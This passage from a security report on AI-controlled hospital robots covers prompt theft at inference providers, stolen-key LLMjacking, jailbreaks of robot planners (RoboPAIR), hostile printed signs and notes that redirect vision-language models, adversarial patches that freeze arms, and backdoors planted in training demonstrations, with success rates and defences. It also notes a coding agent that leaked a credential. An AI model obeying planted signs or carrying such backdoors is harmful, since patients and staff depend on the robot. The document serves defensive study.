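Guards also don't prevent forged attestations. An attacker who extracts a key from an unguarded server elsewhere can use it to forge attestations for a machine anywhere, and an attestation doesn't normally show where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a processor is in a secure location, or accepting only specific processors known to be in one. A hospital that relies on attestation should ask its provider for one of these checks.

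For a robot in a customer's hands, the exception covers the most likely attacker, a thief or dishonest owner who can open the robot and take as long as they like. The 2025 attacks were on server processors with removable memory modules, while many robots have memory soldered to the board, so the same equipment might not fit. A robot maker shouldn't rely on that difference to protect a valuable model or a password that works throughout the hospital.

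The safer course is to give each robot its own password, which the hospital can cancel, and to keep the valuable weights in a data centre.

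## What follows when an AI provider or a customer's account is compromised?

Someone who steals the robot cannot reach weights stored in a data centre, but the planner then depends on companies that the hospital may never have heard of. Several of these companies can handle the same request, and an attacker who breaks into one may be able to read the requests of all its customers. An attacker can also steal a customer's access key and use the models at that customer's expense. Both kinds of attack happened repeatedly in the second half of 2026.

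### From the application to the hardware

The robot's integrator may send requests to the model through an intermediary. Many developers use a router such as OpenRouter, which accepts requests through one interface and passes each one to an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. The provider may rent its GPUs from another company or forward the request to another provider.

| Party | What it does | What it can read |
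|---|---|---|
| Integrator's application | Puts the prompt together and holds the access keys | Everything, including retrieved documents and tool results |
| Router | Chooses a provider | The whole prompt and answer, and which customer sent the request |
| Inference provider | Runs the model, or resells another company's service | The whole prompt and answer |
| Company behind a reseller | Runs the model for the reseller | The whole prompt and answer |
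| Hardware owner | Rents out the GPUs | The memory of its machines, unless confidential computing protects it |

TLS encrypts the connection between each company and the next, but each company decrypts the request before passing it on. The German blog post *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) quotes HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos: "every hop can see the entire prompt and response."

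Each company can also change the answer. Security Arsenal, a security firm, describes a decoy model server that ended up in directories of "free" models under the names of popular ones. A real coding agent connected to it and sent its conversation, file listings and a list of the functions it could run on the developer's machine. The decoy's operator did nothing with these, but could have replied with commands for the agent to carry out. An intruder at the robot's provider could likewise send a command to the door tool.

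### What zero data retention covers

Many providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. If a provider keeps this promise, an intruder won't find earlier prompts on its disks. But the provider still needs readable prompts to run the model, so an intruder can copy new requests as they arrive.

A promise of zero data retention (ZDR) also binds only the company that makes it. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that OpenRouter's customers can set `provider.zdr` to true, which limits a request to services that promise ZDR. They can also set `provider.data_collection` to `deny`, which excludes providers that may store data. Opting out of training excludes only providers that train on prompts. All these settings select providers by what they promise, without checking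 whether they keep those promises.

Companies may also keep part of a prompt for other purposes. On 24 November, the Chinese AI company MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has turned the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the addresses. It found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties. This is only partly reassuring, because a private link can give anyone who has it access to a confidential document.

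Together AI, a US inference provider, kept samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mostly from four days in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents published a credential for the private store that held the samples. An outsider used that credential to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

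### Two million prompts with planted secrets

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos tested such promises from the outside by sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. The prompts contained canary tokens, which are secrets whose only purpose is to reveal when someone uses them.

The tokens included web links and working keys to empty accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each token appeared in only one prompt. When someone tried a key, Amazon's logs recorded the attempt, and Dragos could look up the prompt that had contained the key, along with the model, router and privacy setting used for that prompt.

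Dragos also traced the routes that requests took, using two techniques described in KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Each prompt included a link to an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests, because each router wraps the next company's error message in its own, and the nested messages reveal the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

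Attackers were stealing data from three AI providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft was in mid-July. In the largest theft, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attacker tested some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and passwords, and tried to add new users to keep access, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were flagged for zero data retention (ZDR), meaning the provider was not supposed to store them.

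Other leaks required no break-in. On a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers offered the lowest price, then logged and read the requests they received. One seller took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. A router with no public link to the marketplace was quietly forwarding some of its customers' requests there, so those customers could not have known to avoid these sellers.

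Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab had opened the links in more than half the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection". Dragos didn't name the lab in its publication. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified MiniMax as a company that had exposed data from users who had opted out of retention.

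### What a planted secret proves

Nobody could plausibly guess a random key, so an attempt to use one shows that a person or program had obtained it from the prompt. The attempt alone doesn't show where on the route this happened. In the largest theft, some stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos concluded that the thief was copying traffic as it entered the provider's system. KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause.

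The method also misses thieves who read prompts without using the secrets. Suppose a thief copies a share *s* of a provider's requests and tries a share *u* of the secrets in them. If Dragos sends that provider *n* prompts and each has an independent chance of being caught up in this, then

P(at least one alarm) = 1 − (1 − *s* × *u*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *s* and *u* are both 1%, then 1,000 prompts give about a 10% chance of an alarm and 10,000 give about 63%, which helps explain why the experiment needed so many prompts. If *u* is zero, no number of prompts will set off an alarm. That could happen with a spy who wants medical records and never touches an AWS key, so three breached providers is a minimum. That count also can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many providers were tested and how many prompts each received.

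One episode at the Chinese lab shows that somebody had kept a secret link from one of Dragos's prompts, but not necessarily the rest of the prompt. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent the prompt, someone posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and inferred that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. But a security log that contained only links, like the one MiniMax describes, could have supplied the full link. The people who opened it may have been investigating Dragos's complaint.

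OpenRouter responded on 22 November, announcing in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's service for one model. Some of the withdrawals were precautionary, so those endpoints may not have broken their ZDR commitments. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method for continuous testing and will require validation before it restores any endpoint's ZDR status.

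Neither company has named its three providers, and the two sets may differ. Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenRouter apparently removed AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, but relies on a social media post for this.

### The breaches of October 2026

AI developer platforms store customers' keys as well as their prompts. A customer who runs an application on such a platform usually saves the application's passwords and access keys there as environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. An intruder can therefore collect keys to many other services in one place.

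At least nine of these platforms disclosed incidents in October, according to Wiz's overview *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026). The table shows six of the platforms and the causes they had given by the end of the month.

| Company | Date | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 October | Access to credentials |
| Zeabur | 14 October | Access to credentials |
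| Lightning AI | 15 October | Access to credentials |
| OpenCode | 16–17 October | A "legacy system" |
| Railway | 20 October | Probably a flaw that let the intruder gain extra privileges in its build system |
| Warp | 23 October | Possibly software or a service from an outside supplier |

Zeabur had published a full account of its incident and Railway a preliminary one, while most of the other incidents were still under analysis. Even "access to credentials" is only a partial explanation, because it leaves open how the intruder obtained them. Lightning AI had suffered the package attack in April, but Wiz doesn't claim that the credentials came from that attack.

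The public reports agree that the intruders were looking for stored environment variables, especially keys that gave access to AI models. It is much less clear whether one group was responsible. Andromeda, another affected company, called its incident part of an "industry-wide attack", but Wiz found no single flaw or supplier that linked the cases.

Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp also reported signs of an "agent swarm", meaning many AI agents attacking in parallel. This is plausible, since agents can speed up a break-in and Wiz's subtitle refers to "agentic attacks", but Wiz's article gives no technical evidence that would distinguish a swarm from people running ordinary scripts. Dragos had more specific evidence of AI use, because the thief behind two of its three breaches used an AI-driven hacking tool called ARTEX that identified itself in Amazon's logs. But ARTEX identified itself in only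 a small fraction of the traffic, and the thief used it only to check that stolen keys still worked.

Zeabur is closing because of its breach, and the damage also reached other companies. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists Cursor, Notion and Uber among those affected through Fireworks. Fireworks then disclosed another incident, and *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in November that it exposed some conversations with Notion's AI assistant. Notion users could have had private text exposed through a company they had never heard of.

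### One stolen key and 800,000 calls

LLMjacking is using someone else's access to a model while they pay for it. Wiz traced two cases to one of the breached platforms because companies' keys that had been active on its machines suddenly appeared elsewhere.

Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone using a home internet address tested both keys during a one-minute sweep of several organisations' keys. The test request failed with Claude Fable 5.1, then succeeded with Opus 5.5. For the next few days, each key was used for only 14 to 120 calls a day. The calls on the two keys came about a minute apart, so a single program was probably checking that both keys still worked.

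Wiz describes in detail what happened to one of these keys. Four days after the first test, someone tried the key on models from many different makers, then checked the account's usage limits. Heavy use began 22 seconds later. Over 30 hours, until the key stopped working, the thief made about 800,000 calls to models on Amazon Bedrock, an average of more than seven a second. About 90% succeeded, and three quarters of the successful calls went to Anthropic's Opus models.

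The stolen key's permissions let Amazon spread calls across regions of the world. The thief sent every call this way, and Amazon slowed or refused only about 6% of them for exceeding usage limits.

Wiz doesn't give the bill, but Google has published figures for other cases. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off access. These are the worst cases Google observed. They are consistent with Wiz's numbers. About 720,000 successful calls in 30 hours is 576,000 a day, which would cost $100,000 at an average of about 17 cents a call. Calls with long prompts or answers can cost that much.

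Thieves can try stolen keys faster than a person could respond. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that contained canary AWS keys. On 29 August, a visitor took 17 sets of keys and tried them on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds.

### Who buys stolen access

Brokers resell stolen access, which gives thieves a quick way to make money from a key. In Wiz's case, the attacker tried models from many makers, which would fit a broker checking what they could sell. The buyers may only want expensive models at a low price.

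Some people who use stolen access may want to copy the models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, which can require very many answers. OpenCode and CommandCode, another of the nine platforms, both blamed their breaches on distillation attempts. Read and McCarthy also see distillation as a source of demand for such access, and note that Chinese AI labs have been accused of it. Nanos and colleagues argue that Anthropic's efforts to prevent distillation have turned inference providers and GPU clouds into targets. The argument makes sense, because a stolen key belongs to a customer whom Anthropic or Amazon has no reason to block.

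None of this identifies the buyer in Wiz's case. Three quarters of the successful calls went to Opus, which would fit either a distiller or programmers who like Opus. The content of the calls could help distinguish the two, but Wiz describes only the calls' number, timing and destination.

### Who could have limited the damage?

Three companies had some control over the stolen key. The customer created it and chose its permissions, the platform stored it, and Amazon carried out the calls made with it. The platform's security failed, but the charges went to the customer's account.

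A customer usually can't inspect a provider's security. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argues that users of AI services may lack both the bargaining power and the technical visibility to demand better security, while each supplier can reasonably say it is only one part of a longer supply chain. But customers control what they send, which companies they send it to and what their keys allow. The table applies this to the robot's integrator.

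| Control | What it would have changed | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived keys | The key in Wiz's case would have expired before the heavy use began | The test within 30 minutes, and new keys for an intruder who was still inside the platform |
| A limit on spending or calls | The heavy use would have stopped early | An outage if the robots share the limit |
| Fixed regions and models | Amazon would have refused more calls, and all calls to models the planner doesn't use | Slower theft of the permitted model |
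| Separate accounts | Other projects' data and budgets would have been out of reach | Damage within the robot's own account |
| Canary keys in prompts | The integrator might have learned of a breach within hours | The theft itself, and thieves who never try the keys |
| A local model | No outside company would have received the prompts | The work of securing the hospital's own server |

Red Canary's *AI infrastructure* recommends short-lived keys with narrow permissions, and a fast procedure for replacing any that leak. In Wiz's case, a key that lasted one day would have prevented almost all the loss. Such a key would not have protected the prompts in Dragos's experiment, because the thieves were reading requests and didn't need the customer's key.

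A usage limit has to block calls, because an email alert may go unread, and much of the heavy use in Wiz's case happened overnight. Suppose the hospital's robots make 5,000 calls on a busy day and the integrator sets a daily limit of 10,000. At the average rate in Wiz's case, a thief would reach the limit in less than 23 minutes, but the block would also stop the robots. If each robot had its own key and limit, the theft of one key would leave the other robots running.

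The integrator could also watch for calls from unexpected places. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes rules for detecting unusual internet addresses, working hours and software. Such a rule might have caught the first test in Wiz's case, since the key's earlier calls came from the platform's machines and the test came from a home connection. The newsletter also recommends logging calls to models. But if those logs include whole prompts, they become another store of patients' data that someone could steal.

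The simplest way to protect prompts is to put less information in them. The planner needs to know where a box should go, but probably not whose medicine is in it, so the integrator could replace the patient's name with a delivery number. Buying directly from the company that runs the model also removes the router and any resellers, but this is not a complete solution, because Dragos found a large US provider still opening a secret link more than two months after receiving it.

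Confidential computing would also help, but two incidents in November show how it can fail. Miller reports that the breached server at Phala was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, which ran inside the protected area. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have observed requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode.

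Moore calls running a model on one's own hardware "the only option where nobody else gets to read your prompts". Dragos considers this worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive work, and the cheapest complete machine it lists costs $6,950. A hospital could run an open-weight model on a server in its own building. A thief who took a robot would not get the server, and the weights would already be public. But the hospital's staff would then have to do the provider's job. They could easily make the same mistake as NEAR AI, which, according to Miller, had never set the administrator password that SGLang needs to protect the function the intruder used.

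## How can an attacker steer a robot without breaking into its computers?

Running the planner on a server in the hospital would keep patients' names from outside companies, but it wouldn't protect the robot from the people around it. A robot has to take in speech, signs and camera images from its surroundings. Someone who controls a few of these may be able to change what it does without stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw.

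### The control loop

A robot repeats the same cycle many times during a task. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, the Wuhan University survey, writes one cycle as

(*u*, *m<sub>t</sub>*, *o<sub>t</sub>*) → *s<sub>t</sub>* → *h<sub>t</sub>* → *p<sub>t</sub>* → *a<sub>t</sub>* → *r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> → *x*<sub>*t*+1</sub>

When the robot delivers a box, *u* is the nurse's request, *m<sub>t</sub>* is whatever the robot has stored or retrieved, and *o<sub>t</sub>* is what its cameras and laser scanners record at time *t*. From these it builds a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, a description of its surroundings such as "the lift door is closed". It then reasons (*h<sub>t</sub>*), forms a plan (*p<sub>t</sub>*), such as waiting for the lift, and produces an action (*a<sub>t</sub>*) that its control software can carry out. The action changes the robot's own condition (*r*<sub>*t*+1</sub>),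 such as its position, and the world around it (*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub>). The sensors record the result, and the next cycle starts.

If a language model does the planning, the plan is text or a short program that engineers can log and another program can check before anything moves. A vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction into movements, often without producing a readable state or plan. Its output is a list of numbers, such as how far to shift and turn a gripper. If the gripper goes to the wrong cup, the numbers don't show whether the model misread the image, followed a sign or has a backdoor.

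The hospital's delivery robot has a separate planner. If the hospital added an arm to take medicines off a shelf, a vision-language-action model might well control the arm.

### Spoken and written commands

Someone who can give a robot commands can try to jailbreak it. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, the first automated method for this. An attacking language model writes a request, the robot's model answers, and a judge model scores the answer's harmfulness from one to ten. Another model scores whether the robot has the functions the answer uses. The attacking model then rewrites its request, for up to ten rounds.

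The check on functions is one of the main additions to PAIR, an earlier method for chatbots. PAIR often produced a tutorial instead of an action, or code that called functions the robot didn't have. The researchers tried both methods on three systems, using seven harmful tasks per system, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and five trials per task.

| System | What counted as success | Direct request | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
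|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a self-driving model given short traffic videos | A harmful driving plan in text | 5 of 35 | 9 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | Harmful actions by the planner, including answers to the user | 1 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that uses GPT-3.5 | The requested movement by the real robot | 3 of 35 | 17 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

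The Go2 result is the strongest because the attack counted as a success only if the robot moved. The researchers found the prompts on a computer and then spoke them to the robot through its phone app. A perfect score in 35 trials doesn't prove that the attack always works, since a method that works 90% of the time would get that score about once in 40 experiments, and five attempts at the same task are not fully independent. The models are several generations old, so these figures don't measure the robots on sale in late 2026.

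A much simpler attack worked almost as well. After the Go2 refused a harmful request, the researchers repeated it without the harmful context, leaving only ordinary movements. This succeeded in 34 of 35 trials. Walking forward one metre is harmless in an empty room but dangerous if someone is in the way, so a model can't decide from the words alone whether to refuse. The Go2 could also switch off its obstacle avoidance, because its model was allowed to call the function that did so.

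Later attacks exploit the same gap between words and effects. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes Blindfold, an attack in which apparently harmless language hides an unsafe physical effect. In another attack, false but plausible warnings keep a robot stopped or distracted. A hospital robot can't ignore all warnings from passers-by, because some of the spills they report will be real.

### Signs that a robot obeys

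An attacker can use a sign to give a robot a command. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small robotic vehicle that used either GPT-4o or InternVL, a smaller open-weight model. They parked a second vehicle in front of it, so the model should have ordered a stop, and put up a printed sign telling it to go on.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the parked vehicle | Sign beside the route |
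|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The percentages are the share of photographs for which the model output an order to proceed. The vehicle's camera took these photographs in different positions and lighting. The percentages don't measure how often the vehicle collided with something. One of GPT-4o's explanations included a warning about a possible collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

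The attacker found the signs by testing many on the model beforehand, varying first the words and then features such as colour. The attacker also knew the developer's instructions to the model. In a drone-landing task with GPT-4o, a sign with well-chosen colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time. Signs with the best words in plain black and white succeeded 25.5% of the time, and those with good words and good colours succeeded 72.8% of the time. Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a full loop in a simulator, where the drone's view changed as it flew. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs with one.

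In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test without searching for the best wording. They photographed a robot arm's workspace, which held plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, with a printed note on the table. Three models had to plan where to put a piece of fruit, but the arm never moved. The experiment combined 20 hostile notes and one harmless note with three layouts and three ways of wording the request, and repeated each combination ten times per model, for 5,670 trials.

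| Model | Mentioned the hostile note | Obeyed it, if mentioned | Overall attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The last column is roughly the product of the other two, so a model can resist by missing the notes or by refusing to follow them. Missing them is less reliable protection, because a larger note or a sharper camera could make the notes easier to detect.

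Notes that only labelled a basket never worked, but those that posed as a system update, an operator's order or a safety rule succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini. Giving the robot a more explicit request raised the success rate of attacks on Gemini from 21.3%, when the request named only the basket, to 41.2%, when it stated the whole sorting rule. This was partly because a note could replace the stated rule. All three models are now old, and newer ones may resist better, but a hospital has many official-looking notices that a robot has good reason to take seriously.

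### Why a sign and a corrupted image need different defences

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. As with the loading-bay sign described earlier, the model had read the words correctly, so better vision would not have helped.

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences. An instruction to ignore text in the scene reduced attack success on GPT-4o from 27.0% to 6.7%, and asking the same model to check its plan in a separate call reduced it to 4.1%. Software that found and covered all text in the image reduced it to zero for every model. Covering the text does no harm when the job is sorting plastic fruit, but a robot that handles medicines may have to read their labels.

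A rule limiting what signs can change would suit the delivery robot better. For example, the robot could avoid a lift that a sign marks as out of order, but take its destination only from the nurse's request. A false sign about the lift would still cause a detour, but it wouldn't send the medicines to a thief.

A rule of this kind doesn't protect against a pattern that makes the robot overlook a trolley. The rule withholds authority from orders, but the pattern gives the robot false information about the corridor. Covering text wouldn't help either, because the pattern needn't contain any. The defences are training on altered images, or comparing the camera with another sensor that the pattern doesn't affect, such as a laser scanner.

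### Patches that freeze an arm

An adversarial patch is a picture designed to make a model act wrongly whenever a camera sees it. The attacker chooses a target action *a*\* and looks for a patch *p* that brings the model's output close to it in many different scenes. In simplified form, the attacker minimises

*L*(*p*) = (1/*B*) × Σ<sub>*b*</sub> ‖π(*o<sub>b</sub>* with *p*, *ℓ<sub>b</sub>*) − *a*\*‖<sup>2</sup>

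where π is the robot's model, *o<sub>b</sub>* is one of *B* images and *ℓ<sub>b</sub>* is the instruction that goes with it. If *a*\* is "don't move", the patch freezes the robot.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures instead of coloured noise. They printed one and placed it near a real Franka robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they took it away and stopped again when they put it back. This demonstration shows that the attack can work on a real machine, but without a trial count it gives no success rate.

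In a simulator, attackers who could see only the output of the open-weight model OpenVLA succeeded 79.3% or 86.0% of the time, depending on which version of the model they used to make the patch. Attackers with access to the model's internals succeeded 100% of the time. The paper labels the 79.3% figure "physical" because that version was trained on real-world data, but the robot arm was still simulated.

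"Success" in these tests means that the arm failed its task for any reason. It failed 23.5% of the time with no patch at all, and 39.5% of the time with an ordinary picture in the patch's place. If *b* is the failure rate with the ordinary picture and *q* the rate with the hostile patch, the share of otherwise successful runs that the attack spoiled is

(*q* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

as long as runs that fail with the ordinary picture would also fail with the hostile one. For the 79.3% figure this gives (0.793 − 0.395) / (1 − 0.395), or about 66%. Han and colleagues do report separately that the arm often performed the chosen action, so these failures were not just confusion.

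Freezing is hard to detect. The robot hasn't crashed or refused, and each command not to move is valid, so a monitor that checks only for dangerous movements wouldn't flag it. The patient waiting for an urgent medicine would still be at risk. In Han and colleagues' comparison, an earlier attack called FreezeVLA had a similar effect in 95.4% of simulated runs, but it required access to the model's internals.

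Making a patch without that access took about 205,000 queries, in 100 rounds of 2,048. A visitor could hardly run that many on the hospital's robot, but someone could bring in a patch made on another copy of the same model. Other methods need even less access. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) uses only the public vision-language model that the manufacturer built the robot's model from. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tested its attack on five robot-control models and found that patches also worked on models the attacker couldn't inspect.

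Researchers can partly explain what some patches do inside the model. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compared a model's internal image features with and without a patch, and found strong robot-like features where the patch was. The effect is like adding a second, "phantom" robot to the scene. If the model confuses the phantom with the real arm, it will calculate the next movement from the wrong starting position.

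Attackers can also alter the texture of an object or interfere directly with a sensor. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, includes spoofing and jamming among attacks on sensors. Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal, which can make a laser scanner report an obstacle that isn't there. Jamming drowns out the real signal. Either could stop a robot that is sensibly designed to halt when its path seems blocked or its sensors fail.

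### How small errors grow

Suppose the delivery robot's heading is wrong by one degree. After 10 m, it is

10 m × sin 1° ≈ 0.17 m

or 17 cm to one side, enough to catch a door frame. Normally the control loop corrects this, because the cameras show the wall getting closer and the robot steers away. But the robot's new position also gives it a new view, and the next decision depends on that view. If something in each new view turned the robot by another degree every metre, it would end up

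1 m × (sin 1° + sin 2° + … + sin 10°) ≈ 0.96 m

off course over the same distance.

In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well a simulated arm recovers from such errors. They used a version of OpenVLA that outputs movements in chunks of eight, at 20 movements a second. They added a patch to the camera images, removed it after a set time and let the model continue the task with clean images.

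All of the runs succeeded without the patch. When the patch was removed as soon as it measurably changed the arm's movements, 77.9% still succeeded, but when it stayed for five more chunks, or two seconds, only 36.2% did. Random errors of equal size left 89.9% of runs recoverable, and errors that always pushed in one randomly chosen direction left 87.0%. The patch therefore did more harm than the size of the errors can explain, because it moved the arm into situations from which the model couldn't finish the job.

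Taking down a hostile poster may therefore come too late, and a runtime check has very little time to act. Wu and colleagues inserted the patch digitally at a fixed place in the image, so a printed patch that moves in and out of view could have a weaker effect.

### Backdoors planted in training

Vision-language-action models learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, paired with the instruction for that task. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding demonstrations in which a particular object, the trigger, is in view and the robot does something other than the instructed task.

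Making a robot fail is easier than making it complete a different task, because for the latter it must approach, grasp, carry and put down the right object. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, made a robot complete a different task with only 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. They adjusted the trigger object's texture, size and position until it had a strong effect on the model. They then trained two small sets of additional weights, one on clean demonstrations and the other on poisoned ones, and merged both into the model.

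In simulations with four models and four groups of tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in an average of 78.2% of triggered runs. Longer tasks were harder to hijack. With one version of OpenVLA, the rate was 86.4% on tasks that test spatial relations and 68.2% on long tasks. Without the trigger, the poisoned model completed 95.2% of its instructed spatial tasks and 90.2% of its long ones, compared with published scores of 97.6% and 94.5% for an unpoisoned version. Huang and colleagues also hijacked a real robot this way.

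The likelier attacker is a company or individual who supplies a finished model, because using the separate sets of weights requires control of the training. Someone who only slipped a few bad recordings into a shared collection couldn't do that, so the 1% figure can mislead readers about who could carry out this attack. Two earlier methods, which mix poisoned and clean demonstrations in ordinary training, are closer to what a contributor of recordings could do. With 1% poisoning, the better of the two averaged 15.5%.

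A hospital would have trouble finding a backdoor by testing. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), the trigger has three parts: a certain state of the robot, something in the image and a marker in the instruction. The backdoor never activated when only two were present. A tester with 100 candidates for each part would have a million combinations to try, and finding two of the right parts would not reveal the backdoor. However, this attack needed far more poisoning. On one set of sorting tasks, it succeeded 43% of the time when 10% of the data was poisoned and 70% of the time when 30% was.

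Some backdoors cause failures that look like ordinary clumsiness. *TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a phrase in the instruction to make the robot fail in a chosen way, such as grasping slightly to one side of an object, and tests this in simulation and on real robots. A technician might recalibrate the arm several times before suspecting the model. The Wuhan survey also lists INFUSE, a backdoor designed to survive further training by the customer.

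### Where researchers have looked

The Wuhan survey collected 58 records of attacks up to 15 August 2026, 30 of them from that year. The survey labels 29 records as involving perception and sensors, and 29 as involving action interfaces, such as the code or movement commands through which a model controls a robot. Only two involve memory and other context, such as retrieved documents. These groups overlap because a record can have several labels.

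According to the survey, its counts measure research attention, not danger. Vision-language-action models are a popular subject, and researchers can easily measure in a simulator how altered images affect them. A poisoned memory is harder to study because its effect may appear many tasks later. For the delivery robot, a false ward notice is at least as plausible a threat as a computed patch, since the attacker needs only permission to add a document.

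### From agreement to movement

An attack on a robot has to pass several stages. The model must accept the attacker's goal, produce a plan that the robot is able to carry out, and then the robot must carry it out. By the chain formula used earlier for combined attacks,

P(physical success) = P(agrees) × P(feasible plan | agrees) × P(carried out | feasible plan)

If the three factors were 90%, 60% and 50%, the attacker would get the intended result 27% of the time, but an experiment that checked only the model's answers would report a 90% success rate. These numbers are invented, but the gap does occur in practice. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks, notes that in an early study called BadRobot, jailbreak attempts often failed to produce physical actions. The robot may be unable to reach an object, lack a skill, or be stopped by a collision limit.

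In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a simulated robot accepted a false claim that a fridge was broken and abandoned its real task, but couldn't carry out the alternative that the attacker wanted. This counts as a success only if the attacker's goal was to stop the robot rather than redirect it, so researchers need to state the goal before they count successful attacks.

The Wuhan survey recommends reporting two rates, one for plans that meet the attacker's goal and one for final physical states that do. The leading experiments stop at different points:

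| Experiment | Last thing measured | Real machine? |
|---|---|---|
| RoboPAIR on Dolphins | A plan in text | No |
| RoboPAIR on the Go2 | A movement | Yes |
| CHAI on the vehicle | An order based on a photograph | Camera only |
| CHAI on the drone | The landing place | No |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | A plan based on a photograph | Camera only |
| Han and colleagues, success rates | Failure of the task | No |
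| Huang and colleagues | Completion of the attacker's task | In some trials |

A study's label can obscure these differences. For example, the Wuhan survey lists the study by Samarakoon and colleagues, under an earlier title, as a test on a real robot, but only the photographs in the study were real.

In a simulator, researchers can repeat a trial thousands of times and know exactly where every object ended up, without the risk of hurting anyone. But simulators often idealise cameras, physics, communication delays and safety stops. The survey therefore recommends testing first in a simulator, then with real sensors, and finally on a complete robot at low speed with an independent emergency stop.

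## How are a robot's network, control software and fleet attacked?

An attack that uses a sign or a patch works only if the robot's model reacts as the attacker intended. An attacker who can send messages inside the robot may be able to bypass the model and command the motors directly. These messages travel through middleware, the software that connects the robot's sensors, planner and motors.

### How robot middleware works

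ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is widely used and divides a robot's software into separate programs that exchange messages over named channels called topics. A program that sends messages on a topic is a publisher, and one that receives them is a subscriber. In the delivery robot, the laser scanner's program might publish distances on one topic. The navigation program would subscribe to that topic and publish speeds on another, which the motor program would read.

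ROS 2 usually runs on DDS (Data Distribution Service), a messaging standard that lets programs find one another automatically if they are on the same network and have the same domain number. Engineers can therefore add a second camera without changing the rest of the robot. But by default, an attacker's laptop on that network can join just as easily, because the domain number is not a password.

ROS 2 has security features, but developers have to turn them on. Each program then has a signed list of the topics it may use and a certificate that proves its identity. ROS 2 can also encrypt messages.

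### What a forged message can do

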